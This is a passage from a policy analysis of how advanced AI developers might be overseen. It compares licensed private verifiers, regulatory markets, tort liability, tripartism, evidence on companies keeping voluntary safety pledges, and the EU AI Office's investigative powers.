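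Once the system was running, it could adapt faster than a statute that named particular tests. The outcome the bill requires is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Verifiers propose their own methods for judging this, and they lose their licences if new technology makes those methods obsolete. Commerce must review its framework rules every year. But two honest verifiers could disagree about whether a useful coding model is worth a small chance of disaster, and a developer could reasonably complain about a penalty that depended on which of them it had hired.

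The bill lets Commerce raise the computing threshold that brings a model under the law, but not lower it. Training methods keep improving, so developers may build equally dangerous models that use too little computing to be covered.

Supporters of voluntary standards also worry about delays to new products. Most of the *FRONTIER Act* would not delay a release, because the developer can publish its report on the day the model comes out. Warner's July bill would delay one by 21 days, less than the 30 days of government access developers can already offer under President Trump's voluntary scheme. The 45 days in the Schatz and Warner bill are a heavier burden, but still far short of the months a full licensing process might take.

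### Would it know enough?

A regulator needs experts to narrow the developers' lead in knowledge, but the government will struggle to match AI companies' salaries. The bills try to bring in expertise from outside. Warner's July bill would use the NSA's existing AI Security Center and put technical experts on the NIST board, including some affiliated with AI developers. Those ties create some risk of regulatory capture, so the bill requires members to disclose their interests and stay out of votes that would benefit their employers. The *FRONTIER Act* provides for expert panels and relies on private verifiers for most of the technical work. Klobuchar wants any Senate agreement to make developers work with government experts on testing.

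Hiring experts does not help if nobody knows how to measure the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules and concluded that the most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. This lack of methods is the best objection to a regulator that would approve or block models on their merits. It applies equally to the auditors companies have promised to hire under the White House accord, so it is not a reason to prefer voluntary audits.

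A regulator could also do useful work before the science of AI risk matures. Even without a theory of catastrophic risk, an inspector can check whether a company ran the tests it described, reported a break-in on time or let too many employees copy its model weights. It would make sense to penalize such breaches first, and to add penalties based on judgments about acceptable risk once different examiners reach similar answers about the same model.

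### What about small firms?

Audits and reports cost money, and a large company can spread the expense over far more customers than a small one can. Some in the industry have objected to the June House draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Legislators have mostly responded with size thresholds. New York's law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the June draft used the same figure for its main duties.

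The *FRONTIER Act* also has a spending test. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For the six-monthly assessments, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. An ordinary software start-up that builds on someone else's model would owe none of these reports or audits. A smaller company that trained a model above the computing threshold would still have to publish a safety report and disclose incidents, but a company that could afford so much computing would hardly be small in the usual sense. The cost to small firms is therefore a weak objection to these bills, though it would be a good objection to a licence required of every AI company.

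The thresholds may even exempt too much. Because the *FRONTIER Act* requires both revenue and spending, a company that had raised and spent $5 billion but had not yet sold anything would not count as large. It would need no safety framework or audit, even if it was running a very capable model internally. Warner's July bill avoids this by covering models based on what they can do, regardless of their developer's revenue. But the government does not yet have the reliable tests of dangerous capabilities it would need to apply that definition.

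## The case for dividing oversight among private auditors, courts and public watchdogs

Most of the bills in Congress would leave one federal department or board to decide whether a developer had broken the rules. If its officials lacked expertise or grew too friendly with the industry, few others could step in. Some scholars would therefore give part of the job to private firms, courts or citizens' groups. Their proposals would still require a public body with the power to punish.

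### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic want governments to decide what AI regulation must achieve and private firms to work out how. They doubt that legislatures can write technical rules fast enough. Governments have mostly turned instead to industry standards bodies, which voters cannot hold to account and which have produced mainly procedures rather than technical requirements. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, give the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that tells a business to set objectives such as fairness but lets it decide the technical details.

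Under their scheme, the government first names an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several of them and requires every AI company in the field to hire one. That regulator sets detailed requirements for the company, monitors it and, with the government's authorisation, can fine it. The government audits the private regulators' results and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that falls short.

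AI companies can switch regulators, so a private regulator that finds a cheaper way to test models can win customers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the first version of the proposal, explains that private regulators are not supposed to compete on how far they achieve public goals, because meeting those goals is a condition of their licence.

Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to the risk that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of a leading model had to hire a licensed red-teaming firm, which would attack the model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would license firms whose work justified "high confidence" that the model would not give terrorists significant help. The group would decide what counted as high confidence and could raise the standard after seeing how the firms performed. The verifiers in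 the *FRONTIER Act* would hold similar licences.

The scheme could make the government's task easier, because officials might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. Each private regulator would also have a reason to expose a rival that cheated. Several countries could license the same regulator while setting different goals for it, which would spare AI developers from dealing with a separate regulator in every market.

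A company might choose the most lenient private regulator. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators could help their customers cheat, and they rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent it. That threat should work for self-driving cars, because a government can count crashes. It works less well for rare disasters. Suppose a lax regulator's customers have a 2 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. After five years, there is a 90 percent chance that the regulator still has a clean record and looks as good as a strict competitor. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results, and for that it would need much of the expertise it had hoped to get from the market.

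The market for overseeing the most advanced models would also be small. Hadfield and Clark say that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were developing a particular type of AI. A private regulator with two customers would have a strong reason not to offend either. Officials might also hesitate to revoke its licence if no other regulator could take over. They could cap each regulator's market share or make it easier for developers to switch, but neither step would increase the number of developers.

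Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a cautionary example. Two of the airliners crashed after the US aviation regulator had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems. Government inspectors had warned repeatedly that the regulator's oversight was inadequate. A regulatory market for AI would need a public body with the money to check private regulators and the will to shut down a bad one.

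### California's licensed verifiers

Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy oversight, whereas a California bill, SB 813, originally encouraged them to seek it by offering protection from lawsuits. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of these bodies. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used its certificate as a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

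The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), its analysis of that version of the bill, that immunity from lawsuits gives people less reason to be careful. The committee also found weak controls on the certifiers. Each would have audited its own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could not have changed its plan for certifying models. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

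Legislators first reduced the defence to a "rebuttable presumption", under which a court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. They later dropped the presumption too. The governor signed the rest of the bill on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

The new law, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit may help a developer persuade a court that it was careful, but it does not block the claim.

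Fathom and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, call SB 813 the first state framework of its kind, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. For now, it mainly prepares for compulsory audits. Several earlier California bills required audits, but none had become law with that requirement intact by July 2026, according to the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Business groups had objected that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no professional standards, some of which SB 813 could supply.

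In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and the state's attorney general can read the report.

### Making developers pay for harm

The Judiciary Committee's objection to immunity assumes that fear of lawsuits makes companies careful. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, would increase that fear. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them, should play the leading role in governing advanced AI. A developer that had to pay for all the damage it caused would buy any safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented, without being told to. Officials would not need to know in advance which safeguard was best.

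Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that under current US law, victims generally have to prove that a developer was negligent, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. He would instead apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability.

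He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and more of it for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Insurers would have their own money at stake, so they would have good reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. If no insurer would cover a model at any price, the developer could not legally release it.

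Liability deters less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and bankrupt a developer worth $50 billion, the developer stands to lose only a twentieth of the total, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster. Insurance increases the amount that can be paid, but insurers can run out of money too, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to hear the case. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible.

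He proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident happens. In the example above, the developer could not pay for $950 billion of the damage. If one such disaster were expected for every 1,000 smaller accidents with the same cause, a court could add $950 million in punitive damages to the compensation for each smaller accident. The developer would then face the full expected cost before any catastrophe happened.

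The figure of 1,000 is hard to establish because nobody has records of AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. If the true figure were 10,000, the right award would be $95 million. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only where the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. That limit is sensible, but the court would have to answer another hard technical question to apply it.

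Harm that victims cannot trace is a separate problem. A hospital whose records are stolen may never learn whether the thieves used AI, let alone whose model it was. If victims can identify the model in only a quarter of cases, its developer pays for only a quarter of the harm. Strict liability does not help, because a victim still has to prove who caused the damage. A court could make up the difference by quadrupling the damages in proven cases, but it would need to know what share of cases went untraced.

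Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil disagrees, but his own plan needs substantial public administration, because somebody has to measure how dangerous a model's capabilities are, decide how much insurance it needs and stop uninsured developers from operating. A public body could also make developers keep the records that victims need to trace harm. Liability could do much of a regulator's work for ordinary accidents with a known cause, but van der Merwe and his colleagues have the better case when it comes to catastrophes.

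### Tripartism

Lawsuits over harm usually start after the damage is done. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, scholars of regulation, would involve outsiders earlier, while the regulator is still dealing with the company. They set out this idea, which they call tripartism, in a 1991 article and in their 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*. The book defines tripartism as giving a public interest group, such as an environmental charity or a trade union, all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

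*Tripartism*, a 1991 article, tried to solve a dilemma. An inspector who deals with the same company for years can build trust and overlook trivial breaches in return for real improvements. But this familiarity also makes it easier for the company to win the inspector over. The article points out that the usual protections against capture, such as rotating staff and limiting their discretion, make this useful cooperation harder.

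The book uses a game about air pollution, taken from earlier work by John Scholz, to explain the problem. Each year the company either complies with the aims of the law or evades them, and the regulator is either flexible or strict. The table shows how much sulphur the company removes and what it pays in compliance costs and penalties.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
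| Company complies | 100 tons removed; company pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; company pays $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons removed; company pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; company pays $3 million |

In any single year, evasion saves the company $1 million whether the regulator is strict or flexible, and strictness removes another 25 tons whether the company complies or evades. But if the company evades and the regulator is strict, the company pays $3 million to remove 75 tons, when compliance and flexibility would have removed 100 tons for $2 million. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, the regulator can prevent this by staying flexible while the company complies and turning strict when it evades. Evasion then saves the company $1 million once, but costs it an extra $1 million in each year that evasion and strict enforcement continue.

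Suppose a company can save $1 million a year by evading the rules, as long as it has captured its regulator and the regulator stays flexible despite the evasion. If capturing the regulator costs $300,000 a year in lobbying and favours, the company comes out $700,000 ahead. Now suppose that three public interest groups can also prosecute, and that each costs as much to win over as the regulator. The company has to capture all four, because any one of them can take it to court, and that costs $1.2 million a year, more than it saves. Some campaigners may not be for sale at any price, and Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any company would try to bribe the US consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

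A single group would not be enough with these numbers, because capturing two overseers would cost only $600,000. An AI developer might gain billions by releasing a model early, so it could afford to win over many groups. Tripartism in AI would therefore depend more on finding people who cannot be bought than on raising the total cost of capture.

### Who guards the public interest group?

The group could become corrupt, and so could any overseer appointed to watch it. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead make the group's position contestable. Its members could vote out corrupt leaders, and a rival group could compete for its seat. For this to work, ordinary members must be able to see what their leaders agreed to, so Ayres and Braithwaite would open the regulator's information to every member.

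AI makes such openness harder because some evidence is too dangerous to share with thousands of members. If only a few vetted representatives saw that evidence, the other members could not easily judge whether the representatives had given in to the company. Members could still see less dangerous information, such as whether the company ran the required tests and met its deadlines.

A group might also be too aggressive and prosecute a cooperative company to please its donors. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups often behave this way because regulators shut them out. A group that cannot tell whether a company is complying has little to lose by always demanding punishment, while one with good information and a part in the negotiations can bargain for real improvements. A group that did prosecute would also have to convince a judge.

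There is little evidence for dividing oversight this way. Scholz studied workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states and found that enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, which is a much weaker role than taking part in negotiations, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their own case for tripartism, in which public interest groups join negotiations between regulators and firms, as purely theoretical, although most Australian states had adopted similar workplace safety reforms. Under those reforms, elected union representatives could accompany inspectors and pursue a case that an inspector had wrongly dropped.

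A union is a natural watchdog for a factory because its members are the people at risk. The people at risk from an AI model may be spread across the world, and no existing group clearly speaks for them. Any group that became their watchdog would need money to hire technical experts. It would also need a regulator with investigative powers, because otherwise it would have no official files to read and no negotiations to join.

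### When responsibility is scattered

Dividing oversight creates a risk that everyone will assume somebody else is checking. After an accident, the developer could point to its private regulator's approval, the private regulator to its government licence, and the insurer to both. Hadfield and Clark concede that new layers could make regulation more complex and opaque, and easier for bad actors to exploit.

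Overlap is still useful if each overseer can act without waiting for the others. A public interest group can prosecute when the regulator will not, and a victim can sue even if an auditor approved the model. Overlap becomes dangerous when one overseer's approval keeps another from acting, as a certificate would have done under the first version of SB 813. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight, so neither the courts nor a regulator gave them much reason to be careful.

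Somebody must also be able to stop a dangerous model quickly. An auditor can withdraw its approval and an insurer can cancel a policy, but a developer can ignore both actions unless the law requires it to have approval and insurance to operate. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan modelled on aviation, in which qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models and developers could not release those that failed. Private testers could do most of the technical work under this plan, but only a public authority could enforce the ban.

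## Whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces

AI companies have kept many of their voluntary promises, especially those that required little of them or that customers would have wanted anyway. They have done worse on security and outside scrutiny, and the leading developers have weakened the promise that required the most sacrifice, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous. An exact tally is impossible because a company that publishes nothing about a promise may have either kept or broken it.

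### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 76 percent of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

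The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. But a "no" meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish any. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of a broken promise if a company could have kept the promise without outsiders noticing. The table gives the average score for each promise and a rough judgment of whether outsiders would notice a company keeping it.

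| Promise | Average score | Could a company keep it without telling the public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can trace them | 92% | Hardly, but half the companies made no such content and most of those got full credit anyway |
| Report on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% | No |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Partly |
| Share information about risks with other companies and government | 53% | Yes |
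| Test models by attacking them | 35% | Yes |
| Help with problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% | Yes, though companies like to advertise such work |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Hardly, since outsiders have to know about the reward |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | Yes |

Model weight security has two average scores because the paper lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero but gives it full marks in the detailed results. Both averages are low. Companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published something useful about theirs.

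The clearest failures are in public reporting, where a company breaks its promise by publishing nothing. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. Even some of these failures may not be broken promises, because the July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and some signatories barely develop models of their own.

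The scores may also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

A high score also does not show that the promise changed what a company did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The study did not compare signatories with companies that never signed, so it cannot show how much of this work would have happened without the White House commitments.

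### Safety frameworks and the pledge to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which say how a developer will identify and limit severe risks. This promise is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), twelve companies published one. Six others that had made the promise did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in the summer of 2026.

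A company can publish a framework that promises very little. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third, and this is a reason to treat the ranking with a little caution.

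These scores measure what companies promise in writing rather than what they do, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score higher than a careful one with a thin framework. xAI said in its framework that it would share the results of its safety evaluations, then released its Grok 4 model without the document in which developers usually report them.

Many of the promises are too vague to break. In their frameworks, companies often say that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or they judge a model's risk against what competitors have released. All twelve companies also scored zero on letting outside evaluators report without interference.

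Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each promised to stop development if their models approached certain danger thresholds and could not be made safe. All four have since weakened or dropped the pledge, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do, and OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival behaves differently. A company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors, but that was equally true when the companies made the promise.

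Openly rewriting a framework is also safer for a company than breaking it, because deception law does little about a promise the company has already withdrawn. Stelling and colleagues add that unless a company logs its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

The institute's finding about pauses is more solid than its grades. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index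 penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. That may be a fair complaint about its grade, but it does not explain Mistral's missing framework.

The grades also measure good practice more than whether companies keep their promises. DeepSeek, for example, received a failing grade even though it never signed the Seoul commitments. The reviewers rely mainly on what companies disclose, so the Future of Life Institute accepts that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work.

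### Companies that stopped disclosing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids that problem by scoring only disclosure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions about topics such as training data, safety tests and how people use their models. The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

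The fall partly reflects changes in the index. In 2025 the researchers made several questions stricter and added newcomers such as xAI, which scored 14. But companies that were in both editions also did worse. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The stricter questions may explain some of that, but not why AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in the 2024 edition, did not do so in 2025.

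Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a very high one. If so, bad publicity may bring the worst performers up to the average without making any of them excellent.

### Responsible Care

To find out whether a voluntary programme changes behaviour, researchers need to compare companies that joined with companies that did not, and to measure something other than paperwork. They have done this for the American chemical industry. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and transporting chemicals safely. In its first decade, the programme required no outside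 checks, and the association did not expel members that ignored the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, some owned by members and some not. They compared each plant's toxic emissions with the amount expected for its size and type. Members did not improve faster than other companies, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly.

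One possible explanation is that companies with the worst pollution problems had the most reason to join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used differences in regulatory pressure to predict which companies would join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Their estimate relies on the debatable assumption that regulatory pressure affects pollution only through companies' decisions to join. Still, neither study found the improvement the programme had promised.

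The likely reason is free-riding. A member that skipped the work could still use the programme's name and benefit from the goodwill that more careful members earned. A badge for AI companies that sign a safety accord could create the same temptation. The chemical studies were possible only because federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions, and no comparable public data exists on how safely AI companies behave.

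### When an inspector is watching

Companies regulate themselves better when a regulator is watching them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for, reported and fixed their own violations. Some plants accepted, in effect promising to police themselves, and Short and Toffel tested which of them went on to comply better with the law.

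Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators frequently inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had joined under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of compliance. Frequent inspection therefore seems to help companies keep their promises, but threatening them into making promises does not. Because companies chose whether to join, the study cannot completely separate the effect of inspections from differences between the plants. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

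Supporters of voluntary AI standards can point out that the willing volunteers did better than the threatened ones. But a regulator could inspect and fine all of these plants, whereas no inspector checked whether the companies that signed the White House commitments kept them. The finding about poor records also suggests that voluntary standards have the least effect on the companies people worry about most.

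### New York's bias audits

A legal duty can be almost as weak as a promise if companies decide for themselves whether it applies. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

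The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The rules leave much else open, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they do not settle whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision.

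Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports another count, which found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The other 373 employers in the students' sample did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided theirs played too small a part in hiring to count. Outsiders could not tell these employers from ones that had ignored the law, which is why Wright and colleagues called the problem "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. Most of the tools may have been fair, but employers with embarrassing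 results also had an incentive to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer protection agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city has promised to improve, DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports.

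The 17 cases were only possible violations, but the gap between 17 and one suggests that the law's fines had little chance to deter companies. A company has little reason to fear a $500 penalty when the agency cannot tell whether the law covers the company.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had a much stronger regulator than New York's employers did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the 737 MAX before any airline could fly it, but it let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Regulators in many countries delegate this way because manufacturers have far more engineers and know their aircraft better.

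The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and let it operate at lower speeds. Some FAA officials who needed to know about these changes did not learn of them. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure, and he described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

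The company also kept information from the officials who decided what training pilots needed. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about MCAS. As a result, pilot manuals in the United States did not mention the system. Faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

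The FAA could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it lacked information about MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software. The people checking MCAS worked for Boeing, which wanted to sell the plane. Any AI law that lets developers test their own models and report the results could have the same problem, even if the regulator can block a release.

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in December 2020. The new law required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say over which company employees could act for it, and limited what the agency could delegate before reviewing a critical design itself. The FAA had already taken back the final check on each new MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of those checks. Commercial flying became very safe under the same system, and one terrible failure does not show that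 delegation usually fails. But aviation also has compulsory accident investigations and decades of shared engineering standards, which AI mostly lacks.

### Are the early scores unfair?

Supporters of voluntary standards can fairly say that AI safety is a young field. Stelling and colleagues accept that AI developers may naturally score low when compared with industries that have practised risk management for decades. A company that copied the best part of every competitor's framework would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies have at least developed ideas worth copying under voluntary standards.

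Some practices have also spread. Of the eight companies in the White House study that made audio or image models, six helped run a shared standard for labelling AI-made content. Several developers have delayed or restricted a release because of their own tests, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which is otherwise scathing about companies that write their own rules and grade themselves. A promise that does not work well on its own can still be a useful starting point for law. Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice, and California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice now build on them.

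Companies have also become more willing to answer questions. The Future of Life Institute surveys developers about practices they have not made public. In December 2025, it announced that five leading companies had taken part for the first time (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Five of nine companies answered the next survey, though xAI no longer did. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies.

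The field's youth can explain low scores, but not why companies withdrew promises. Goodwill also doesn't explain all the progress. Several developers published fuller frameworks in 2026, when, the Future of Life Institute notes, American and European compliance deadlines were approaching. That fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies take their own promises more seriously when a regulator is watching.

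### When voluntary standards work

The carmakers' promise to fit automatic emergency braking was the most successful of these cases. It was easy to check, and nearly every carmaker in the market had signed, so none lost much by paying for it. The pledge to pause AI development was harder to check because each developer set its own danger thresholds and judged whether it had reached them. Stopping could also have cost a developer billions while its rivals carried on.

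Companies also disclose more when outsiders ask them to. The average score on the transparency index rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, largely because the researchers asked companies for reports and the companies disclosed things they had never published before. The gains did not last. Researchers cannot force companies to report every year, and in 2025 some important developers sent no report.

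There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions matters most, but the conditions suggest which parts of the 2026 White House accord the companies are likely to keep. Hiring an auditor by 31 December is cheap and easy to check, so failing to do it would be embarrassing. The companies seem less likely to fix an expensive problem that the auditor finds, because the public may never hear of it.

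## What a regulator can find out inside an AI company

A company that hires its own auditor can use the contract to set what the auditor sees, but a regulator with investigative powers does not need the company's agreement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had such powers over general-purpose AI models. It can require a developer to hand over documents, test the developer's model from the inside, and order changes to the model or its removal from the market. These powers apply to any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

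A regulator investigating a company under the AI Act can request information (Article 91), test its model (Article 92), and order corrective measures (Article 93).

### Asking for information

The Commission prefers to start by talking. It held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers for a year before it could compel anything, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as its "first tool of choice". The formal powers are for cases where talking does not work. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can expect more trust, while those that did not, such as Meta, can expect more requests and more detailed ones, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

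The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation the law already requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending the request.

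Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". That phrase has a fixed meaning in EU competition law and in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under those laws, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false answer. To force an answer, the Commission must adopt a binding decision, which the company can challenge in court.

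Article 91 has no such division. The developer must supply what the Commission requests, and The Next Web reports that the Commission can fine it for the refusal alone, so a developer takes a risk if it ignores a request, even one titled "simple". A developer that considers a request too broad has less clear options. It can ask for more time if it gives good reasons, but it may not be able to challenge the request in court, because EU courts review binding decisions and whether an Article 91 request counts as one is untested.

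### Getting inside the model

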